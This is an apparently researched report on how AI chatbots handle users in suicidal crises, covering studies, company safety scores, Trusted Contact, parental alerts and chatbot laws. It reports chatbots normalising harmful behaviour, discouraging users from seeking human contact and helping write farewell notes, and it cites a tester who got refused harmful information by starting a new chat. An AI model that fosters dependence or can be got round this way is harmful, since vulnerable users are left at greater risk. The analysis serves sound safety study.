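Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, in a mental health crisis. The most common trigger (40%) involved someone close to them, such as a death, an affair or a family fight. One respondent's crisis was about a boyfriend who was also their only support. Only four people described being actively suicidal at the time, so the accounts mostly concern other kinds of crisis.

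Afterwards, 60% took a step that crisis research supports: 22% used a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One respondent calmed down enough to call their regular therapist in the morning. Another 16% went to sleep. Nobody called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one.

These accounts show that a conversation with a chatbot can lead to contact with people, but not how often it does. The study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have slept or called their therapist anyway. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. People whom a chatbot had left much worse off may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it. Five of the ten authors worked for Microsoft.

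In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, three-quarters of respondents often found their chatbot conversations helpful, and only 3% often found them harmful. Respondents who had been suicidal in the past year reported about as much benefit as the rest, but also more harm, more reliance on the chatbot and more attachment to it.

More than half of respondents (54%) said a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 44% among those without active suicidal thoughts and 67% among those with them. Of the 21 respondents who had recently stayed in a psychiatric hospital, 19 reported at least one of these problems. People who used chatbots more often for support were no more likely to report any of them. Chatbots may handle severe distress worse than milder distress, or people in severe distress may raise subjects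 that chatbots tend to handle badly.

### Therapy chatbots and general assistants in trials

Most trials have tested chatbots built for therapy. Older ones such as Woebot mainly chose from prewritten replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question distressing thoughts and change their behaviour. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial, college students used Woebot for two weeks. Their depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only information, a moderate effect.

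Newer therapy chatbots compose their own replies. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial of 210 patients in which Heinz and colleagues tested a month's use of one such chatbot, Therabot. Varadarajan and colleagues cite this trial among those that found fewer symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems, but note that such trials tend to exclude people in acute danger.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a therapy chatbot. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. These are large changes, though 57% of participants did not respond. The study also had no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have happened without the chatbot, because people often sign up for help when they feel worst. Some of the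 authors work for Slingshot AI, which builds such chatbots.

Researchers often have ties to the companies whose apps they test. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish at three sites. Two of the six authors work for the app's maker and sit on its board, and a third holds shares in the company.

The woman is using a general assistant, however, so the most relevant trial is *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two kinds. For three weeks, 44 adults had sessions with a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 used neither. Scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT than with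 no chatbot. Neither chatbot made a significant difference to anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

The near-tie suggests that a therapy label adds little, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those given no chatbot may have been disappointed. The researchers recruited some participants through an app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

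Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. That rule would have excluded most of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, because they were already in treatment. Excluding such people protects them during a trial, but they can still use ChatGPT outside it. The trials provide some evidence that talking to a chatbot eases mild depression for a few weeks, but almost none about people who are suicidal.

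### Does it make people lonelier or more dependent?

Many people try a companion chatbot because they are lonely. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness, especially when users felt heard, and research suggesting that long-term use could deepen users' disconnection from other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower well-being and less contact with people. But people may turn to a companion more when their lives are already getting worse, so this correlation doesn't show that the companion caused the decline.

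Randomized studies of chatbot use have found smaller effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

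This finding is only a correlation, although it is the one most often cited as proof that heavy use is harmful. The researchers randomised the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might both talk more and feel lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot. In the randomised comparison of topics, personal topics left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones but less dependent on the chatbot.

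Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's manner instead. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal workings. The warmest displayed feelings, claimed to have experiences and acted as though it cared about the relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. Over four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics.

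In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with warm versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions did not improve their emotional or social health, and people found them no more helpful than the cold ones.

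Kirk and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of dependence, in which someone wants the chatbot more while liking it less. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 assigned a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to that level of warmth.

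After a month, participants who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate study, in which people had only one conversation, suggests that discussing politics helped a little and discussing personal matters made no difference, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The participants were members of the public who had short daily sessions, and someone who is suicidal and types for hours might respond quite differently.

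In a fourth trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small effect, and met more people in person, but their mood did not improve. They were still less lonely two weeks later, though this result is less reliable because 34% of the one-day group had dropped out by then, compared with 24% of the two-week group.

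Few of these people used ChatGPT for comfort, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the collected conversations. Some said that without AI they had asked friends or colleagues for help. Small favours can keep people in touch, so the evenings the woman spent on her job application with AI may have reduced her contact with other people even before she mentioned how she felt. But the effect of giving up AI was no larger for people who used it more each day, which is further reason to doubt that hours of use alone explain loneliness.

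### Why safeguards weaken in a long conversation

A model composes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. In a short exchange, its training on how to respond to suicidal users strongly influences what it writes. After two hours, the model also has to stay consistent with hundreds of messages. If it has already agreed with a user that nobody understands her, the easiest next reply is to agree again. Signs of danger may also be spread over many messages, each harmless on its own. A remark about giving away a coat means little unless the model connects it with what the user wrote an hour earlier.

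Longer conversations carry more risk even if the model's replies don't get worse as they go on. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of a serious fault, independent of the others. A conversation with ten replies then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one serious fault, and one with 100 replies has about a 63% chance.

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2025 show how much a test of single messages can miss:

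| Appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation that an older model had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored nearly perfectly on single messages but responded appropriately in only slightly more than half of the longer scenarios. In the third test, the model had to continue a real conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. An older Claude had handled some of these conversations badly. Anthropic compares this task to steering a ship that is already moving. Because the scores measure how well a model can recover, they can't be used to estimate how often conversations go wrong.

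In October 2025, OpenAI also described long conversations as particularly challenging, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. It didn't explain whether this meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If it meant replies, someone who chats for hours could still receive several unreliable ones.

### What a company's score measures

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave desired replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to cause failures, so users would normally see a lower rate of undesired replies.

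OpenAI counts a reply as "desired" if it fits a guide the company wrote describing good and bad responses. Outside clinicians reviewed the guide, wrote ideal answers and rated replies, but OpenAI decided the guide's contents, and software graded the test. A language model also graded the tests in OpenAI's addendum on the same update. Anthropic defines "appropriate" using people's stated preferences and its own view of Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts.

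These choices affect the score. Anthropic's longer tests check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources "without being overbearing". If one company considers a third mention of a crisis line overbearing and another considers it a duty, they will train different chatbots, and each chatbot could score well on its own company's test. Comparing Anthropic's score of 86% with OpenAI's 91% therefore can't show which chatbot is better.

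The scores also don't measure what happens to a user. A reply could meet every point in the guide and still leave the woman feeling that she had read a leaflet, while a clumsier one might lead her to wake her sister. To find out, someone would have to ask her a week later how she is, whom she has talked to and whether she still thinks about suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues report that no clinical test of general chatbots has been shown to predict how high-risk users fare. Company scores are still useful for catching dangerous replies before release.

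Both companies have released newer models since those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports mental health results comparable with those of Claude Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 across a group of tests that includes user wellbeing. Such comparisons can show that a model performs worse than its predecessor, but not how often it still fails.

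Independent testing avoids relying on companies to assess their own models. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from about eight developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours the study measured. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, and they helped users connect with human support more often than older models did.

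The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models helped with creative writing even when the details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes. Models can apparently recognise despair when a user states it plainly but miss it in a request for editing. Transluce also found that, apart from crisis banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the bare models. Audits of bare models may therefore reflect what users see better than companies suggest, though this study also used simulated users.

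### When a new chat starts from nothing

A conversation can also go wrong because the chatbot doesn't remember the previous one. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found this when its staff posed as teenagers for its 2026 risk assessment, *Claude*. Within a single chat, Claude took signs of suicidal thinking seriously, gave crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back. But in one case, Claude refused to give a tester detailed information about harmful substances, then gave it when the tester opened a new chat.

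Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but the testers found its age checks inconsistent and easy to avoid. They also complained that Claude asked follow-up questions in nearly every exchange, including sensitive ones when it should have been referring the user to real-world care.

The testers praised Claude for persistently redirecting users, but the declined-referral audit found that Claude models stopped after the user refused once. The results may differ because the testers used models from earlier in the year, through the app, which has a crisis panel. The testers based their verdict on their own judgement, not on teenagers' outcomes, but a product that doesn't retain from one chat to the next that a teenager is suicidal is a poor choice for emotional support.

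OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a remedy for this kind of forgetting. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. If the woman disclosed suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question in a new chat on Wednesday, the note could change how ChatGPT interprets the question.

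In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% across several conversations and by 50% within single long conversations. OpenAI published no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model responded safely. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a warning sign. Users may also hold back if they learn that ChatGPT will use what they disclose in later chats. Still, a good friend would remember an earlier conversation, and remembering seems to be part of the care a company owes someone it has begun to help.

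### Support without dependence

The chatbot could begin by asking the woman what happened today and helping her put the events in order. It would ask directly about suicidal thoughts. Then it might ask who in her life would want to know, help her write a two-line message to her sister, and let the conversation end without asking another question to keep her there. If she came back the next evening, it would ask whether she had sent the message.

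Ajmani and colleagues use the term "bridging" for helping a person become readier to approach someone for support. Many users aren't ready to act on a referral when they first receive it, so the 16 clinicians and advocates interviewed for the study suggested small steps, such as naming supportive people, practising what to say and finding a local service. One interviewee, who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, warned that some people seek reassurance compulsively, and that a chatbot that always supplies it can worsen their anxiety. It might be better to tell them that it is all right not to know.

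The evidence for each part of such a conversation varies a good deal:

- A less intimate manner has the best support, because Kirk and colleagues randomised it. Cooler versions produced less attachment at no cost to helpfulness or health. But 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the others, so the aim should be a friendly manner that doesn't court a relationship.
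- Helping people organise their thoughts has only correlational support. Among 98 respondents in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, this was the chatbot behaviour most closely linked to having delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges.
- Avoiding certain invitations also rests on correlations. Respondents relied more on chatbots that acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking.
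- Being honest about its limits is what users say they want. Of seven qualities, respondents rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest and emotional warmth lowest. Nobody has shown that it makes them safer.
- Encouraging contact with people in the user's life is something OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to do. Its score for handling emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% in the October 2025 update, but that measures ChatGPT's replies and not whether anyone saw more of their friends.
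- Reminders to take a break during long sessions arrived at about the same time. OpenAI reported no separate result for them.

None of these studies tested the whole approach with suicidal people. A randomised trial of bridging would need to measure loneliness and contact with other people as well as suicidal thoughts, preferably over a month or more. Keeping participants for a month is feasible, since 89% finished the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. Including people at risk would require staff who could phone anyone whose answers got worse.

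## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: bringing another person in

A chatbot can help the woman with the job application write to her sister, but she may never send the message. NPR (2026) reported on a young woman who had confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died by suicide. In such a case, the company has information that could lead someone who loves the user to help, and it has to decide whether to share it. Since May 2026, OpenAI has let adults make part of that decision in advance through an optional feature called Trusted Contact.

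### From nomination to notice

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the feature works:

1. The user names one adult in her settings, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.
2. OpenAI sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger.
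4. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify her contact. It also encourages her to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no part of the conversation.

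Either person can withdraw at any time. OpenAI states on its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that a conversation goes to reviewers only after the user has received the warning. The feature doesn't cover work or school accounts.

Suppose the woman had named her sister in the spring. At 2 a.m. she writes that she has been thinking of killing herself, and the warning appears. She has a little time to call her sister herself, which would probably be easier on both of them than a message from a technology company. If she doesn't, her sister may have her phone on silent and not see the notice until seven. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

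The notice is so short that her sister can't tell whether the woman wished she wouldn't wake up or had made a plan, so she has to ask. Leaving out the details protects the woman's privacy, but a frightened relative then has to judge the danger with less information than the reviewers had.

### Who signs up

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). Neither the reporter, who used ChatGPT, nor her editor had come across the feature. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during setup. When they asked ChatGPT about it by voice, it first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI said Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and seems suicidal.

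That suggestion would come too late for the woman at 2 a.m. because her sister is asleep and must accept the invitation before OpenAI can notify her. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Doctors' offices similarly ask every new patient for an emergency contact.

Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who advised chatbot companies on their wording, runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts. In focus groups, members said they would like to name a contact while they were thinking clearly, but they had already found that other people could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because seriously suicidal people often believe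 they are a burden. Trusted Contact may therefore attract people who already have somebody to call and miss many who are more isolated.

Without figures for notices sent, mistakes made and contacts who got in touch, outsiders can't tell whether the feature keeps anyone safer.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose again that OpenAI's software flags 90% of users at serious risk and 1% of everyone else. If it scans the conversations of 1,000,000 users in a week, 1,500 of whom are at serious risk, it flags 1,350 of those and 9,985 of the others, so only about 12% of its flags are right.

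The software wrongly flags only one in 100 of the users who are not at serious risk. But these users outnumber those at risk by more than 600 to one, so most flags are false alarms (the base-rate problem).

Human review can remove many of the mistakes. Assume that reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 10% of the wrong ones. A company could instead leave out the reviewers and make its software much stricter, so that it catches only 30% of those at risk but flags just one in 10,000 of the others. If every user had a trusted contact, the results would be:

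| | Software alone | Software, then reviewers | Stricter software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices about users at risk | 1,350 | 1,215 | 450 |
| Notices about other users | 9,985 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of notices that are right | 12% | 55% | 82% |
| Users at risk with no notice | 150 | 285 | 1,050 |

Human review keeps nearly all the benefit and spares about 9,000 families a needless fright. But it also means that strangers read the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who are not at serious risk, and some of those conversations will mention an affair or a diagnosis. Stricter software avoids this intrusion but misses most of the people it is meant to find.

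Low enrolment would matter more than any of these error rates. If one user in ten had a trusted contact, and people at risk were as likely as others to have one, reviewers would approve notices for about 122 of the 1,500. Perfect detection would raise that to 150, and doubling enrolment instead would raise it to 243.

ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm. If a tenth of them had a trusted contact, the software in the example would send reviewers about 1.1 million conversations a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy 2,700 people full time. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, which suggests that either far fewer people have enrolled or OpenAI's software flags far fewer conversations than the software in the example.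 If it flags fewer, it probably also misses more people in danger.

A false alarm can still help, because many wrongly flagged users will be miserable though not in danger, and a text from a sister could do them good. How many false alarms a company can accept therefore depends on what happens after each one.

### Help that shares nothing

If Claude's crisis banner appears when it isn't needed, the user can dismiss it with a click. In *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. After the banner appears, it won't appear again for about two hours. A user whose thoughts get worse half an hour after dismissing it therefore won't see it then, although Claude can still raise the subject itself.

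ThroughLine, which checks and lists helplines, supplies the numbers. Anthropic says ThroughLine's network covers more than 170 countries. The banner may also offer Koko's digital safety plan, which takes about five minutes, guides the user one step at a time, and doesn't require a name or an account. Anthropic suggests filling it in while waiting for a helpline to answer. The best evidence for safety plans comes from plans that patients wrote with trained staff, so one completed alone may help less.

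Anthropic sends no conversations or account details to the helplines or to Koko. Users therefore have one less reason to fear the banner, but nothing happens unless they act. Anthropic will never contact the woman's sister, even if the woman's distress gets worse during the night.

Live transfer to a person falls between showing a hotline banner and notifying a trusted contact. A trainee counsellor writing for BACP, the British counselling association, asked OpenAI for a "Crisis Mode" that connects people to human help in real time and never requires a paid subscription. With a transfer, users wouldn't have to find the courage to call. They might also let the chatbot pass on a summary they had approved, so they wouldn't have to repeat the whole story.

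Respondents to the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues were split over being connected to a human immediately. A button users can ignore would suit both groups better than an automatic transfer. Crisis lines would also need more staff. If one in 100 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate accepted a transfer, counsellors would have 12,000 more conversations a week, about six times the increase in calls that followed Logic's song. A company that transfers users to crisis lines ought to help pay for the counsellors.

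### When companies call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to the police "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", LAist reported. It has become much more willing to report threats against other people. In June 2025, it banned a user's account over possible violence but did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then promised to report credible threats even when the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

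OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has promised a first Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If the report includes how many referrals proved justified, outsiders will be able to judge OpenAI's reviewers for the first time.

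Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026, both over alleged threats to other people. One said he had been joking. The other, who was arrested and charged with a felony, reportedly told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who makes these decisions, how quickly, or what threshold they apply, though he doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent. Neither case shows what Anthropic would do about a user who was a danger only to herself.

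Base rates are a strong reason not to send police to users just because they were flagged as suicidal. Even with the reviewers in the example, about 1,000 of every million users would get a needless police visit each week. These visits can be traumatic, and fear of the police already keeps some people from using crisis services.

An attempt that has already begun is different. If a user writes that she has just harmed herself and won't call anyone, the company no longer has to guess at the danger from statistics, and if it only keeps talking, it may be letting her die. Crisis line helpers usually send emergency services at that point. The company should first urge her to call an ambulance and ask whether it may call one for her. If she refuses, the case for calling anyway is strong. But the company may not know where she is, and unlike a crisis line, it may have no established way to reach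 her local services. A general rule against reporting self-harm protects many users' privacy but leaves these few in greater danger.

### Consent in advance and the risk of silence

Trusted Contact avoids most of this conflict because the user agreed to it before the crisis. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A user who names her sister as her contact is deciding what should happen if she later thinks less clearly. Alerting the sister in a crisis then carries out the user's own plan, even if the user objects at the time.

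She can still remove her sister at any time, though, so her earlier choice doesn't bind her. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether removing a contact after the warning stops a notice that reviewers are already considering. Removal probably should stop it. Overriding her would protect her that night, but people might never sign up if they knew they couldn't change their minds.

The larger danger is that people stop telling the chatbot how they feel. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact* (Allison, 2026) suggests that those most at risk may find ways of writing that avoid detection. That would be worse than having no feature, because the chatbot couldn't respond to their distress and nobody would be notified. The risk should be smaller with Trusted Contact than with police reports, because the feature applies only to people who enrolled. But users who haven't enrolled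 may hear that ChatGPT "tells people" and grow wary too.

To measure how Trusted Contact affects what users disclose, OpenAI could offer it at sign-up to a random half of new users. If that half later disclosed suicidal thoughts less often, the company would have to find out, perhaps through an anonymous survey, whether they felt better or were hiding more.

A user's consent can also be less free than it looks. A controlling partner might insist on being her trusted contact, and he would then learn from a notice that she is suicidal and has been confiding in ChatGPT. When ChatGPT warns her about the notice, it could ask whether it is safe for him to know now, and let her stop the notice or choose someone else.

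### Teenagers, parents and unsafe homes

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, eight months before Trusted Contact. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and OpenAI contacts the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* that it was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life is in imminent danger and it can't reach a parent. It accepted that some alerts would be false, but thought this was better than staying silent. Parents can't read the conversations, and either person can unlink the accounts at any time, according to *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

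Parents have a stronger claim to know than an adult's relatives do, because they are responsible for their child's safety and a 13-year-old's wish for secrecy carries less weight than an adult's. Alerting a parent without the child's agreement at the time is therefore easier to justify, provided that the alerts work and the child is safe at home.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found serious problems with ChatGPT's alerts to parents after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. Its testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. In separate testing lasting weeks, the testers received four alerts. Two were about an account that had sent 541 messages that psychiatrists judged serious enough to call for crisis resources. One arrived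 three hours after the first such message, and the other arrived three days after it.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, but the institute doesn't report how many. Four alerts are also too few to show what triggers them. Either way, a parent who links accounts after a bad evening could wrongly assume that the alerts are already working. The institute also found that mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

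Many parents never link accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

A faster alert isn't always better, as one of the institute's own test characters shows. Amara is 14, her mother is dead, and she lives with an abusive father. She tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but the linked parent would presumably be her father, and an alert might have put her in more danger. The child safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) agreed that chatbots should direct young people to trusted human support, but the paper also warns that a guardian who monitors a child may be the one harming her.

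Amara needs a different adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to add an emergency contact (Los Angeles Times, 2025). But Trusted Contact is open only to adults, who can already choose whom to tell, while teenagers have only the parent or guardian linked to their account. Letting teenagers name a second adult would help, as would asking them whether home is safe before sending an alert. If a teenager says no, reviewers should look for help elsewhere, such as from a child protection service, rather than simply cancel the alert.

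Anthropic avoids the question by restricting Claude to adults. Its software flags a conversation for review when a user mentions being under 18, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who gives her age while explaining why she wants to die could lose access to Claude even if she has told no one else. Anthropic has good reasons to keep children off Claude, but before it closes an account like hers, it should make sure she has been offered a person to talk to.

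## California's chatbot law and the lawsuits: what help the law requires

Companies chose to offer Trusted Contact and Claude's crisis banner, but since January 2026 California has required companies to provide one specific kind of help. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs.

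That definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker advertises. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that it may cover chatbots not designed for purely social use. ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, and many people confide in it, so it probably qualifies. The law excludes simple voice assistants, video game characters that can't discuss mental health, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A bank therefore has no duty under SB 243 if a customer tells its card-payment chatbot that she is suicidal.

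### A referral, and nothing after it

A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis line or text service if they express suicidal thoughts. The company must also publish details of the protocol. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

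When the woman with the job application writes at 2 a.m. that she has been thinking of killing herself, a notice with the 988 number meets the referral requirement. The chatbot could then end the chat without asking whether she is safe, finding out why she won't call, or saying anything else about what she wrote. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues audited nearly always gave that first referral and differed mainly in what they did next, which SB 243 doesn't regulate.

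An earlier version of the bill came closer to a positive duty. It required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version requires a protocol for "preventing the production of" suicide and self-harm content. Legislators moved the emphasis from the user's distress to the chatbot's output, leaving a mostly negative duty and a referral requirement.

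From July 2027, California's chatbot law requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis notices they issued and how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. They must also describe their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that wording treats a chatbot's silence about suicide as a safeguard.

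The number of helpline notices a company reports won't show how many people called a crisis line. A high number could mean that many users are in danger, or that the software sends a helpline number to everyone who mentions feeling sad. The law also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on what these are.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They can also ask a court to order the company to comply. A user whose chatbot gave her a helpline number and then ignored her would probably have no claim under SB 243, but the law leaves any other legal duties in place.

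### New York and other rules

New York's law took effect two months earlier, on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol to take "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expresses, including a referral to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

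New York's law kept the word "addressing", which California dropped. An attorney general could therefore argue that a chatbot hasn't addressed suicidal thoughts if it gives a crisis line number and changes the subject. However, according to an analysis on Mondaq, New York's law doesn't explain what is reasonable beyond the referral, so a company can't be sure what else it has to do.

California's AB 489 bars companies from stating or implying that a licensed health professional is providing an AI's output, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A chatbot can still listen to the woman and help her write to her sister, as long as it doesn't pose as her therapist.

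China's internet regulator proposed a much more demanding rule in December 2025. If a user of a humanlike chatbot explicitly said they intended to die by suicide, the draft would require a person to take over the conversation and the company to try to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. This would be a real duty to help, but a company with ChatGPT's traffic would need thousands of staff to fulfil it, and contacting a guardian could endanger a teenager who is unsafe at home.

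### Why the common law rarely requires a rescue

Under the common law, which judges in countries such as the United States and England have built up case by case, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown usually breaks no law. Many other countries punish people who fail to help. In France, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger, when they could do so without risk to themselves or others, faces up to five years in prison. In Germany, the maximum is one year.

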